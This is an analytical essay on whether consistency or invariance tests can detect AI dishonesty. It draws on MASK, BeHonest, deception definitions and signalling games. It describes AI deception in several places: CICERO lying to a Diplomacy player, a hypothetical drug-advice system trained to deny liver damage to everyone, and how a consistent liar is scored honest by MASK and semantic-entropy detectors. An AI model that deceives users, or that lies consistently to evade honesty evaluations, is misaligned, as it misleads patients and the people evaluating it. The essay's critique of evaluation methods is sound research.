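# Can an AI that tells everyone the same falsehood pass a consistency test for honesty?

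## What does an invariance test ask, and why use it to judge honesty?

An invariance test checks an AI system's honesty by comparing its answers with one another. A tester asks the system the same factual question many times, varying the wording and who seems to be asking, and looks for conflicting answers. The system passes if it makes the same claim every time. The tester doesn't need to know what the system believes, or even whether software can believe anything. Most accounts of honesty do require this knowledge, because they start from the concept of lying, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

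### Lying, sincerity, truthfulness and accuracy

Philosophers have not settled on one definition of lying, but the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) is close to standard. It says that to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false, as long as you believe it is. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers now reject the intention requirement.

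Suppose a seaside town runs a chatbot that answers questions about its beach, and a sewage leak has made the water unsafe today. Depending on which lab report the chatbot has read and what it tells swimmers, there are several ways for things to go wrong:

| What the chatbot holds | What it says | Sincere? | Truthful? | Accurate belief? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | "Safe" | Yes | No | No |
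| Unsafe | "Safe" | No | No | Yes |
| Safe | "Unsafe" | No | Yes | No |

Sincerity is saying what you believe, truthfulness is saying what is true, and accuracy is a property of the belief itself. The top row is an honest mistake caused by a mislabelled sample. The middle row is a lie, provided the chatbot means swimmers to believe it. The bottom row is also a lie on the standard definition if the chatbot is trying to fool people into staying away, even though the statement happens to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery where he is sure his comrade isn't hiding, and the comrade turns out to be there.

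Authors define "truthful" and "honest" differently. *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids false statements, whatever it believes, and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. Anthropic uses "truthful" for a model that sincerely asserts only what it believes, which is sincerity in the sense above.

A test that only compares answers with the facts can't distinguish the top row from the middle one. *Representation Engineering* criticizes the usual truthfulness benchmarks for this reason, since a wrong answer gets the same score whether or not the model knows the right one.

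### Why belief is hard to pin on a language model

We can't distinguish a mistake from a lie without knowing what the chatbot believes. We can infer a person's beliefs from motives, diaries and years of other behaviour. A language model is a program trained to produce text, so the evidence is mostly more text, which isn't always enough to show that it holds a belief.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts an event at 60% likely and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which would make money on average if the 60% were right. The paper finds far fewer such mismatches in the most capable models, so this problem may be fading. Its other problem, deciding what counts as the believer, looks more stubborn. The researchers let a model reason for a while, branched it into separate copies from that point, and asked each copy for its beliefs. Beliefs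 changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so a particular run of a model can hold a belief that the underlying model, asked without that reasoning, does not.

Researchers get around this by using stand-ins for belief. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) approximates a model's internal thinking through its outward behaviour, and supposes that when a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely making something up than reporting a false belief it has learned. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief. These are reasonable working assumptions, but a critic who rejects them can also reject the honesty score.

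Philosophers also still disagree about whether a model can assert anything at all. To assert something is to vouch for your own belief in it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such sentences in *Assertion and Belief*. The models largely recognised the absurdity, but they seemed to do so by recalling a rule about such sentences rather than by working out what the speaker must believe.

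Suppose the town's chatbot tells tourists that the water is safe and tells lifeguards that it is unsafe, about the same water at the same hour. One of these answers must be false, and the tester can establish this without sampling the water or having a theory of machine belief. This is the test's main attraction, especially when the tester doesn't know the answer.

A contradiction between a model's answers shows that at least one of them is false, but calling it a lie takes further evidence. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) recommends building evaluations that catch inconsistent models, on the grounds that inconsistency implies a model did not assert only what it believes. That inference holds only if the model's belief stays the same each time it is asked. If rewording the question changes the belief, both answers could be sincere.

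### The test in symbols

Write the system's assertion as A(q, a, f, w), where:

- q is the question ("Is the water at the north beach safe to swim in today?")
- a is the audience, meaning the person or group the system takes itself to be addressing
- f is the framing: the wording, role or setting in which the question comes, so long as this doesn't change the correct answer
- w is the state of the world, here the actual condition of the water

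The system has assertion invariance if, for a fixed question and a fixed state of the world, every choice of audience and framing gives the same claim:

A(q, a, f, w) = A(q, a′, f′, w) for all a, a′, f and f′.

The test varies only the audience and the framing. When the town repairs the sewer, w changes, and the chatbot can satisfy the equation whether or not it starts saying that the water is safe.

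Applying this test mostly involves deciding what counts as the same question. "Can I swim today?" may have one correct answer for a healthy adult and another for someone with an open wound. The wound is then part of q, so giving these two people different advice doesn't violate invariance. We also need to exclude requests for fiction or advocacy. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, from performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's own view. If a hotelier asks the chatbot for a glowing advertisement for the beach, the advertisement is performative and we should leave it out of the comparison, but we should include the chatbot's reply if the hotelier then asks whether the water really is safe.

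"The same claim" means the same factual content. The chatbot can give a child one gentle sentence and a marine biologist a bacterial count, as long as both learn that the water is unsafe. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues counted answers as inconsistent only if they contradicted each other. Naming two different cities as someone's birthplace is inconsistent, but naming a city and then its country is not. With free-text answers, someone has to judge whether two replies agree in meaning. People seem to be fairly good at this. For *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022), three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers to reworded questions, and their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

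The definition gives a simple score, which is the share of audience pairs that receive the same answer when each version of the question is asked once. With n audiences, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Elazar and colleagues count pairs of paraphrases the same way. If the chatbot tells four groups that the water is safe and a fifth that it isn't, 6 of the 10 pairs agree and the score is 0.6.

The average can hide a lie aimed at a small audience. If the chatbot tells one of 100 audiences a different story, 99 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, but the score is still 0.98. To catch such a lie, it's better to read the disagreeing pairs than to rely on the average.

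### Consistency as a part of honesty in practice

Researchers and developers already treat something like invariance as part of honesty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the most widely accepted definitions rest on self-knowledge (the model recognises what it does and doesn't know) and self-expression, and that some recent studies add that an honest model should be consistent.

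The clearest case is the BeHonest benchmark, from the same year. Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BEHONEST*, scored nine models of the time, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, on self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency. Four of the benchmark's ten scenarios fall under consistency:

- The tester puts the same prompts in five formats that differ in spacing, separators or capital letters, and records the gap between the best and worst accuracy.
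- The tester shows the model worked examples in which the correct option is always (A), and records how much accuracy drops.
- The model answers an open question, and the tester then asks whether that answer is a reasonable one.
- The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the tester replies "Are you sure?", proposes a random wrong option, and sees whether the model sticks to its choice.

None of these varies the audience much, but the persona sycophancy scenario does. The user claims an identity, such as environmentalist, and the tester checks whether the model's stance shifts to match. Chern and colleagues classify this as a test of non-deceptiveness, though in the notation above it changes a and holds q fixed.

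The format scenario can also miss inconsistency because it compares total accuracy. A model that gets 70% right in every format, but on different questions each time, shows no gap even though it changes many of its answers. Counting pairs of answers that agree across formats would catch this. Even when the benchmark does find inconsistency, *BeHonest* acknowledges that the model might be changing its responses dishonestly or might be unable to answer consistently, and the benchmark does not distinguish between the two.

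A more recent example is the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. It requires the factual parts of an answer to an objective question to stay the same however the user phrases the question. This requirement is in the chapter on honesty, directly after the rule against lying. The part on fairness includes a similar example, in which a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

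But OpenAI does not require invariance everywhere. In one of its approved examples, a developer builds a bot named Fred on GPT-4 and instructs it to deflect questions about the underlying model, so Fred tells a user that it isn't sure what it runs on. GPT-4 without that instruction could well answer the same question differently. That difference would be a failure of invariance on a plain matter of fact, yet OpenAI marks Fred's answer as compliant because the developer asked for the deflection.

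OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Model Spec as a target that the company trains towards and evaluates against. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports the evaluation, which uses 596 prompts covering every policy section. Overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. An automated grader scores each response separately against a short rubric. This can catch a model flattering one user, but it doesn't compare the answers that different users get to the same question.

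*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) does make the comparison across users, though it makes no claim about honesty. It conditions models on 18 user identities and measures how much performance for each identity differs from the average. Because this too is a measure of performance, two identities could get equally good scores from different sets of right and wrong answers.

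### A useful screen, or what honesty is?

Someone might make either of two claims for an invariance test. The modest one is that it is a useful screen. A system that gives conflicting answers about one fact has told somebody something false, and the tester can find this out with little effort. Someone who uses the test this way can also use other tests, and doesn't have to treat a pass as proof of honesty.

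The stronger claim is that passing the test is all that honesty requires, at least of a machine. On this view, a system is honest if it makes the same factual claims to every audience under every framing, and no further fact about its beliefs matters. This has some appeal for anyone who has given up on finding out what a system believes. It also goes well beyond BeHonest, which treats consistency as one of three aspects of honesty and tests deception separately.

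Elazar and colleagues, who studied whether models could serve as stores of facts, stated that consistency does not require correct answers and measured the two separately. One of their baselines always gives the most common answer for a type of fact, whatever the question is about, so it gives every person the same birthplace. It scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy. BERT-large, the most consistent of the real models, scored 61.1% and 48.1%.

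The dummy isn't lying, because it has no beliefs and isn't trying to fool anyone. But a liar can give fixed answers too. The standard definition of lying doesn't require the speaker to treat people differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says explicitly that a person can lie to a general audience, for instance by publishing an untruthful report or making an untruthful claim in a television commercial. If the town's chatbot has read the correct lab report and tells every tourist, lifeguard and marine biologist that the water is safe, its answers match for every pair of audiences and it scores 1. This is a counterexample to the stronger claim but not to the modest one, which doesn't require a screen to catch everything.

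## How does a system that tells everyone the same falsehood pass the test?

The beach chatbot scores 1 because its answers match, and nothing else enters the score. To see what this does to a comparison between systems, suppose that a company has run a trial of a new drug and the trial found liver damage. A patient, a doctor, a regulator and an investor each ask an AI system whether it did. The correct answer is yes for all four. Here is what three systems tell them:

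| System | Patient | Doctor | Regulator | Investor | True answers | Agreeing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| C | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

A and C tie for first. B comes last with a score of 0.33, although it gives two people the right answer and C gives it to nobody. B deserves to fail because it told somebody something false. But if C's patient, doctor, regulator and investor compare answers, they will find that they all heard the same thing and will probably trust it more.

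The score would also be a poor thing to train on by itself. Suppose B's developer wants to raise it. If B starts telling the patient the truth, 3 of the 6 pairs agree, and if it then tells the investor too, all 6 do. But B could just as well start lying to the regulator (3 of 6) and then to the doctor (6 of 6). In general, if k of n audiences hear "no" and the rest hear "yes", the share of agreeing pairs is

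[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

Turning every yes into a no, and every no into a yes, swaps k and n − k, which leaves the score unchanged. If a system lies to three people out of four, the score penalizes it for improving, because telling one more person the truth lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.33. Any incentive to tell the truth has to come from another part of the training.

### Why any fixed answer passes

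Nothing here depends on drugs or on there being four audiences. Suppose a system looks only at the question and ignores who is asking and how. We can then write its assertion as a function g of the question alone:

A(q, a, f, w) = g(q).

If we put this into the earlier invariance equation, both sides become g(q), so the equation holds for every pair of audiences and framings, whether or not g(q) is true. The function g could look up the right answer, or it could toss a coin the first time a question comes up and repeat the result from then on.

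A system whose answer also depends on the world, g(q, w), passes too, because the test holds w fixed while comparing answers. For example, a system that reads every trial report carefully and always states the opposite of what the report found will pass.

The converse also holds. If a system makes the same claim to every audience under every framing, we can write its claim as g(q, w). A system therefore passes the test exactly when its claims don't depend on audience or framing. Ten yes/no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of fixed answers, and all of them score 1, though only one set is entirely correct. Adding audiences doesn't help, since C passes all 6 pairs with four audiences and all 4,950 with a hundred.

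Some of those 1,024 sets of answers will contain contradictions, such as a "yes" to whether the trial found liver damage and a "no" to whether it found damage to any organ. A tester could reject these sets by comparing answers to different questions. That is a broader test than invariance, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has argued that such broader consistency checks also have limits.

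A system that repeats a script can even score higher on consistency than an honest one. Suppose A rereads the trial report for each person and misreads it one time in twenty. Two of its answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. C gives everyone the same answer without reading the report, so its answers always agree and it scores 1. The dummy baseline that gave every person the same birthplace beat BERT on consistency in the same way.

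### Russell's objection to coherence

Philosophers encountered a version of this problem more than a century ago, while arguing about what truth is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, a coherence theory holds that a proposition is true because it coheres with a specified set of other propositions. The rival correspondence theory holds that truth depends on what the world is like.

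Bertrand Russell attacked the coherence theory in an essay reprinted in *Philosophical Essays*. His example was William Stubbs, a respectable Bishop of Oxford who died in his bed in 1901, according to *The Philosophers' Magazine*. Russell argued that we could make up a set of false propositions, including the proposition that Stubbs was hanged, and that they might fit together as well as the true ones do, "as in a good novel". In his 1912 chapter *Truth and Falsehood*, he imagined a novelist inventing a whole past for the world that fits everything we know but never happened. In *The Analysis of Mind*, he concluded that, in practice, we have to test beliefs by observation as well as by whether they fit with other beliefs.

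C's four answers agree with one another, as the statements in a novel can without being true. Agreement is a relation between statements, so it can't show whether any of them is true about the liver damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related difficulty for the simplest coherence theory, which equates coherence with consistency. Two propositions can each be consistent with the specified set and still contradict each other, in which case they can't both be true. A and C likewise both pass the test while contradicting each other.

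The parallel has limits. Coherence theorists reply to Russell that truth requires coherence with propositions that people actually believe, and nobody believes the story about the gallows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this defeats Russell's version of the objection. A defender of the invariance test can't use the same reply, because it requires finding out which of its claims a system believes, and the test was supposed to make that unnecessary. Russell was also writing about truth, while the test is meant to measure honesty. His argument shows that C's matching answers may be false, but a system can give false answers without being dishonest.

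It's also unclear how many philosophers held the theory Russell argued against. *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?* argues that none of the textbook coherence theorists really did. This matters for the history but not for the parallel, since Russell's logical point doesn't depend on who held the theory.

Consistency is easier for C than for Russell's novelist, who has to keep an entire plot consistent, because C only has to repeat one word.

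Russell thought coherence was often an important test of truth once we already know some truths, and the same applies to invariance. If the regulator has read the trial report, she can check the answer she received against it. Given a perfect invariance score, she can then infer that the patient, the doctor and the investor also heard the truth, or that they were all misled if her answer was false. She needs the report or some other source because the score alone doesn't show whether the shared answer is true.

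### The same gap in MASK

MASK, the honesty benchmark from Ren and colleagues, looks as if it should do better, because it compares what a model says with what it believes. Whether it does depends on how the tester finds out the belief. For most of its questions the procedure is as follows:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. A second language model reads the reply and extracts the claim, S.
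2. The tester asks about the same fact three times with no pressure. If the three answers agree and the fact is a yes/no matter, two related questions follow. If everything fits together, the shared answer is the model's belief, B. Otherwise the model has "no belief".
3. If S differs from B, the model lied. If they match, it was honest. If it dodged the question under pressure or has no belief, the tester records this separately and does not count a lie.
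4. The tester compares B with the correct answer, T, to measure accuracy.

Suppose C takes the test. It learned about the liver damage in training and believes it happened, but tells everyone that it didn't. Under pressure from an investor-relations department, it denies the damage, so S is "no". Asked neutrally, it says "no" three times. The related questions might be whether any participants had abnormal liver tests and whether the trial report warns about the liver. To stay consistent, C says "no" to both, so B is also "no". Since S equals B, the test classifies C as honest, though inaccurate because T is "yes". A system that had never heard about the liver findings and sincerely thought the drug was harmless would get exactly the same result.

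For a given question, S is the value of A under a pressured framing and B is its value under a neutral framing. Assertion invariance requires A to be the same under every framing, so S = B for any system that has it. The neutral answer, which MASK's procedure treats as special, is still one of the model's assertions.

Suppose C lies less consistently and reveals, in answer to a related question, that some participants had abnormal liver tests. Its answers are no longer consistent, so the test classifies it as having "no belief", which doesn't count as lying either. As long as C keeps answering "no" when asked neutrally, only the true answer, "yes", would count as a lie under pressure.

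The exception is a group of questions in which the tester writes the relevant facts into the model's instructions and then encourages it to mislead the user. Ren and colleagues ask no belief questions here because the instructions already give the model the facts. If C's instructions contained the trial report, a tester could compare its denial with the report and catch the lie. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the leaderboard page for a private set of 500 questions, puts 27% of them in this group. A consistent lie can go undetected in the other questions, where the model relies on what it learned in training or has already said.

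Two further checks in the paper don't close this gap. The first runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts a lie if S differs from B even once. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate from 26.6% to 42.1%, but C's would stay at zero. In the second, after GPT-4o had replied under pressure, Ren and colleagues tried to remove the pressure and asked it whether its reply was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is decent evidence that what MASK records as a lie usually is one, but it doesn't help with a system that repeats its lie when asked again.

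MASK is designed to measure lying under pressure, and it is reasonable to assume that a model with no reason to lie will mostly say what it believes. This assumption becomes a problem only if someone reads the honesty score as covering lies told without pressure.

### Reading MASK scores

The original scores are from early 2025 and are mostly of historical interest. Grok 2 had the highest lie rate, 63.0%, of the 30 models that Ren and colleagues featured. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard of September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) avoided lying on about 95% of the private questions, and Mistral Medium 3 on about 43%. The top score on the later Scale Labs page is 96.28%.

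Other recent results vary just as widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%, against around 45% for Code World Model and comparable models. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK's public questions on 12 models that handle both images and text, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high. Those two models won about as often as average when they played the impostor in a deception game, so a good MASK score doesn't seem to mean that a model is bad at deceiving people. With only 12 models, though, the paper found no statistically significant relationship in either direction.

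The leaderboard score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of questions on which the model lied, so a model gets credit for having no belief. In the 2025 results, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on only 13.1% of questions and scored 86.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%. But Llama was explicitly honest on only 13.9% of questions, compared with Claude's 47.6%, and it dodged or had no stable answer on most of the rest. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post about the benchmark, asks why the leaderboard doesn't use the share of honest answers instead. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also gives a normalized score that leaves out cases where the tester can't identify what the model knows. Both changes are sensible, but C has a clear "belief" and its answers always match it, so it does well on all three measures.

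MASK can also miss lies because it checks only one proposition per conversation, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often lie about something else. When a language model read the full transcripts, it frequently found lies in those MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this does less harm when comparing models, since large differences between them should still show. It is more serious when MASK's labels are used to train or test a lie detector, because the detector would also learn to call C honest.

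Developers rely on these scores. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) treats deception as the rate at which the model lies and measures it with MASK. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, reports that the company's framework had earlier set a limit of 50% and that Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9%. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI lists a variant called MASK-Rectified. C would score well below a limit like 50% on all the questions where the test takes C's neutral answer as its belief.

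### Wrong answers that don't vary

People also use consistency to look for mistakes. A model that gives different answers when asked the same question several times is probably guessing, so many error detectors treat disagreement as a warning sign. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

For each question, the researchers took a model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely next word, and then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. If the greedy answer was wrong but any of the others differed from it in meaning, they called the error inconsistent. Two answers counted as meaning the same thing if each implied the other. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science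 questions, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. In these families, asking again would therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024, and extending the trend to much larger ones would require new measurements.

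Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing detectors could tell wrong answers from right ones, using a measure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. Relying on a detector that scores below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because it tends to give right answers higher error scores than wrong ones.

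These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | What it looks at | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies between samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability | How likely the model found the words of its answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
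| Probe | The model's internal activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe with a second model | The activations of both models | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy comes closest to an invariance test. The detector samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form, the score is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If seven answers share one meaning and three share another, the score is about 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0, the lowest possible value. A self-consistent error will nearly always score 0, whereas a question the model gets right sometimes scores higher because its answers vary. This is probably why the AUROC can fall below 0.5. Across four models and both sets of questions, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent ones.

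The probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, does much better. It still loses accuracy on self-consistent errors, and loses more when its training and test questions come from different datasets. A probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on SciQ fell to 0.73.

The best results came from bringing in a second model. Tan and colleagues noticed that different models tend to have different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. So they gave the first model's answer to a second model to read, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two scores:

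score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe).

They chose the value of λ, a weight between 0 and 1, that worked best on a separate set of questions. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the SciQ questions and Qwen2.5-72B read its answers, the best λ was 1, which means the method ignored Qwen2.5-7B's activations. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.87. It reached 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B as the reader, and even two readers with only 3 billion parameters helped a little.

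This improves on asking one model the same question again, but the extra information comes from outside that model. The second model has its own knowledge, and the probes learn from answers that the researchers have already marked right or wrong. The 9.6% figure comes from a single pair of models built by different companies. Two models that had learned the same misconception, or that the drug company had trained to give the same denial, could overlap far more.

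The experiment is also narrower than an invariance test in one respect, because it repeated each question without changing who was asking or how. An answer that stayed the same through 15 repetitions might still change for a different audience. Tan and colleagues studied errors and didn't test whether any were lies. They suggest that the models may have picked up common misconceptions from their training data, or biases from a later stage of training, but leave the cause open. Their procedure couldn't distinguish a model that had learned a false claim about the drug from one that had correct information about the liver damage and denied it 16 times.

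## Is a falsehood told to everyone a lie or a mistake?

Suppose that three companies each build a system that, like C, tells everyone that the drug trial found no liver damage. The systems came to this false answer in different ways:

| System | Why it says "no" | What it holds about the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken | It learned about the trial from a press release that left out the liver findings | No damage |
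| Lying | It read the full report, and its developer then rewarded denials | Damage |
| Indifferent | Its developer rewarded reassuring answers about any drug | Nothing either way |

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk that is indifferent to the truth "bullshit". A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. The indifferent system isn't lying on the standard definition, because it doesn't believe its claim is false. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes a broader definition from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, on which lying is just asserting something you don't believe. The indifferent system is lying on that definition.

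A tester who sees only the answers has to give all three systems the same score under any scoring rule, because their answers are identical. Asking more questions helps only if the systems answer them differently, and this includes asking a system what it believes, as MASK does.

This is a problem for anyone who defends the stronger claim, that passing the test is all that honesty requires.

### If it says so everywhere, does it believe it?

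The defender's best reply is that the table describes a difference that may not exist. The difference depends on a system being able to believe one thing while telling everyone another, and we can ask what would make that true.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, having a particular belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which observers can often make good guesses. On the view Dennett calls interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett tried to keep something of both views. In his earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971), he argued that a thing is an "intentional system" only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. If the best way to predict a system is to suppose that it thinks the drug is harmless, an interpretationist will say that it does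 think so.

As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter seems to need to know what speakers believe to work out what their words mean, and what their words mean to work out what they believe. Donald Davidson broke this circle with a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes, roughly, that speakers are mostly right and mostly make sense. He thought that nobody could interpret a speaker without it.

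David Lewis's account of language gives the defender only a presumption that speakers believe what they assert. Since speakers normally say what they believe, we can treat an assertion as a sign of belief until something counts against it. Lewis held that a community shares a language through a convention of truthfulness and trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being truthful in this sense means uttering a sentence only if you believe what it means, so belief is already part of the account. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) gives another wording, on which speakers try never to utter untrue sentences, but a system's answers don't show what it is trying to do.

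According to this reply, a system that asserts a claim to everyone and acts on it believes the claim. If the claim is false, the system is mistaken rather than lying, so the test hasn't missed a lie.

Most of the work here is done by "and acts on it". Suppose that the lying system also manages the company's budget. It can spend £60,000 on a stock of liver medicine that will save £100,000 if patients develop liver damage and will otherwise be worthless. If p is the probability it gives to damage, and it only wants to save money, it should buy the medicine when

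p × £100,000 > £60,000,

which means when p is above 0.6. It buys the medicine, and goes on telling everyone that the trial found no damage. Park and colleagues quote a definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were true. By that definition, the system believes that the drug harms people's livers.

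One purchase doesn't settle the matter, since the system might be unusually cautious. But if it also keeps people with hepatitis out of the next trial and books monthly liver tests for everyone else, while taking no special care over hearts or kidneys, general caution becomes a poor explanation. An interpretationist has to consider all of this behavior, whereas the invariance test covers only the answers to one question, so interpretationism is an argument for a much wider test.

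Many chatbots only answer questions, which gives an interpreter less evidence. Park and colleagues reply that linguistic behaviour is behaviour too, and that ascribing beliefs and goals helps to explain why a system sometimes answers honestly and sometimes doesn't. That is a fair point about systems whose answers vary, but a system that always gives the same answer leaves no such variation to explain. Some philosophers also think that behaviour can't settle what a system believes. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that beliefs must be internal states that have meanings and cause behaviour, so two systems could behave alike and believe different things.

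The reply works for a system that acts in every way as if the drug were harmless. Its error is consistent, and it is honest if honesty means sincerity. The patient still takes a drug that may damage her liver, on the advice of a system that passed the test. The drug company might even benefit from the system's sincerity, and could train a system on the press release so that it would believe the false claim and repeat it to everyone.

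### Deception without belief

If the defender calls the lying system deceptive, something other than its answers must distinguish it from the mistaken system. On the usual definitions, that is belief, which the test was supposed to avoid relying on. If the defender says the lying system isn't deceptive because its answers all match, the test measures neither truthfulness nor sincerity, since a system can pass while saying something false that it also believes is false.

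One way to avoid the problem would be to define deception without mentioning the speaker's beliefs, as Park and colleagues do. They define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition requires the hearers to have beliefs, but that poses little difficulty because the hearers are people.

Their main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* against humans. CICERO once went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This message may have made the player trust CICERO more, and Meta had built CICERO to win, so we don't have to decide whether CICERO believed what it said.

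On this definition the lying system deceives people, and so does the indifferent one, because its false answers serve to reassure customers. The mistaken system is harder to classify. If its developer was aiming for accuracy and picked a bad source, the false beliefs are an accident. But if the developer tried several versions and kept the one that sold the most pills, the false beliefs serve an outcome other than the truth, and the system is deceptive even if it is sincere.

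This makes the definition very broad. Park and colleagues include language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, because their training rewards them for imitating human text. Most people would call that a mistake. Park and colleagues are mainly concerned with risk, so it makes sense for them to group everything that systematically misleads people, but their definition is less convincing as an account of what separates a lie from an error.

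The definition lets a critic call a consistent falsehood deceptive without a theory of machine belief. But it doesn't help the invariance test, because we need to know what outcome the answers serve. A system trained for accuracy on bad data and one trained to increase sales can give exactly the same answers.

### Can a signal mislead every time?

Biologists also need a definition of deception that doesn't depend on beliefs, since fireflies and butterflies can mislead predators or prey without intending anything. Philosophers have studied such cases with signalling games, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses what to do.

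In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms says that a signal is misleading if it moves the receiver's probabilities in the wrong direction, and deceptive if the sender does this systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, defend a simpler version, in which a deceptive signal is a misleading one that the sender benefits from sending. Their definition requires a benefit instead of an intention, because the benefit explains why the misleading signal isn't an accident. They don't require the signal to leave the receiver worse off, so that the definition can include white lies.

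This gives a surprising result for consistent falsehoods. Suppose that one new drug in five damages the liver. A share r of advice systems calls every drug "safe", and the rest say "safe" only about the harmless ones. A patient knows r, but doesn't know which kind of system she is using. If it says "safe", the probability that her drug damages the liver is

0.2r / (0.2r + 0.8).

With r at 1%, this is about 0.25%, so she feels almost certain that the drug is harmless. It rises to 11% when r is 50%, and to 20%, where she started, when r is 100%. A false "safe" is therefore most misleading when nearly all the other systems are honest. If every system says "safe" about every drug, she learns nothing from the word. Fallis and Lewis likewise argue that a signal the sender uses in all states is uninformative but doesn't mislead.

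A system that always states the opposite of what the trial found would be useful to a patient who knew this, because she could read "safe" as "harmful". Davidson's charitable interpreter might even decide that "safe" means "harmful" in the system's language. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes the general puzzle that if a signal's meaning depends entirely on the conditions in which the sender sends it, signals are in a sense inherently honest.

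No signal can mislead every time if the receiver knows the sender's strategy and "mislead" means lowering the probability of the true state. Such a signal would lower the probability of every state in which the sender uses it. The receiver would also assign probability zero to every state in which the sender never uses it. Some probabilities would fall and none would rise, so they would add up to less than 1, which is impossible.

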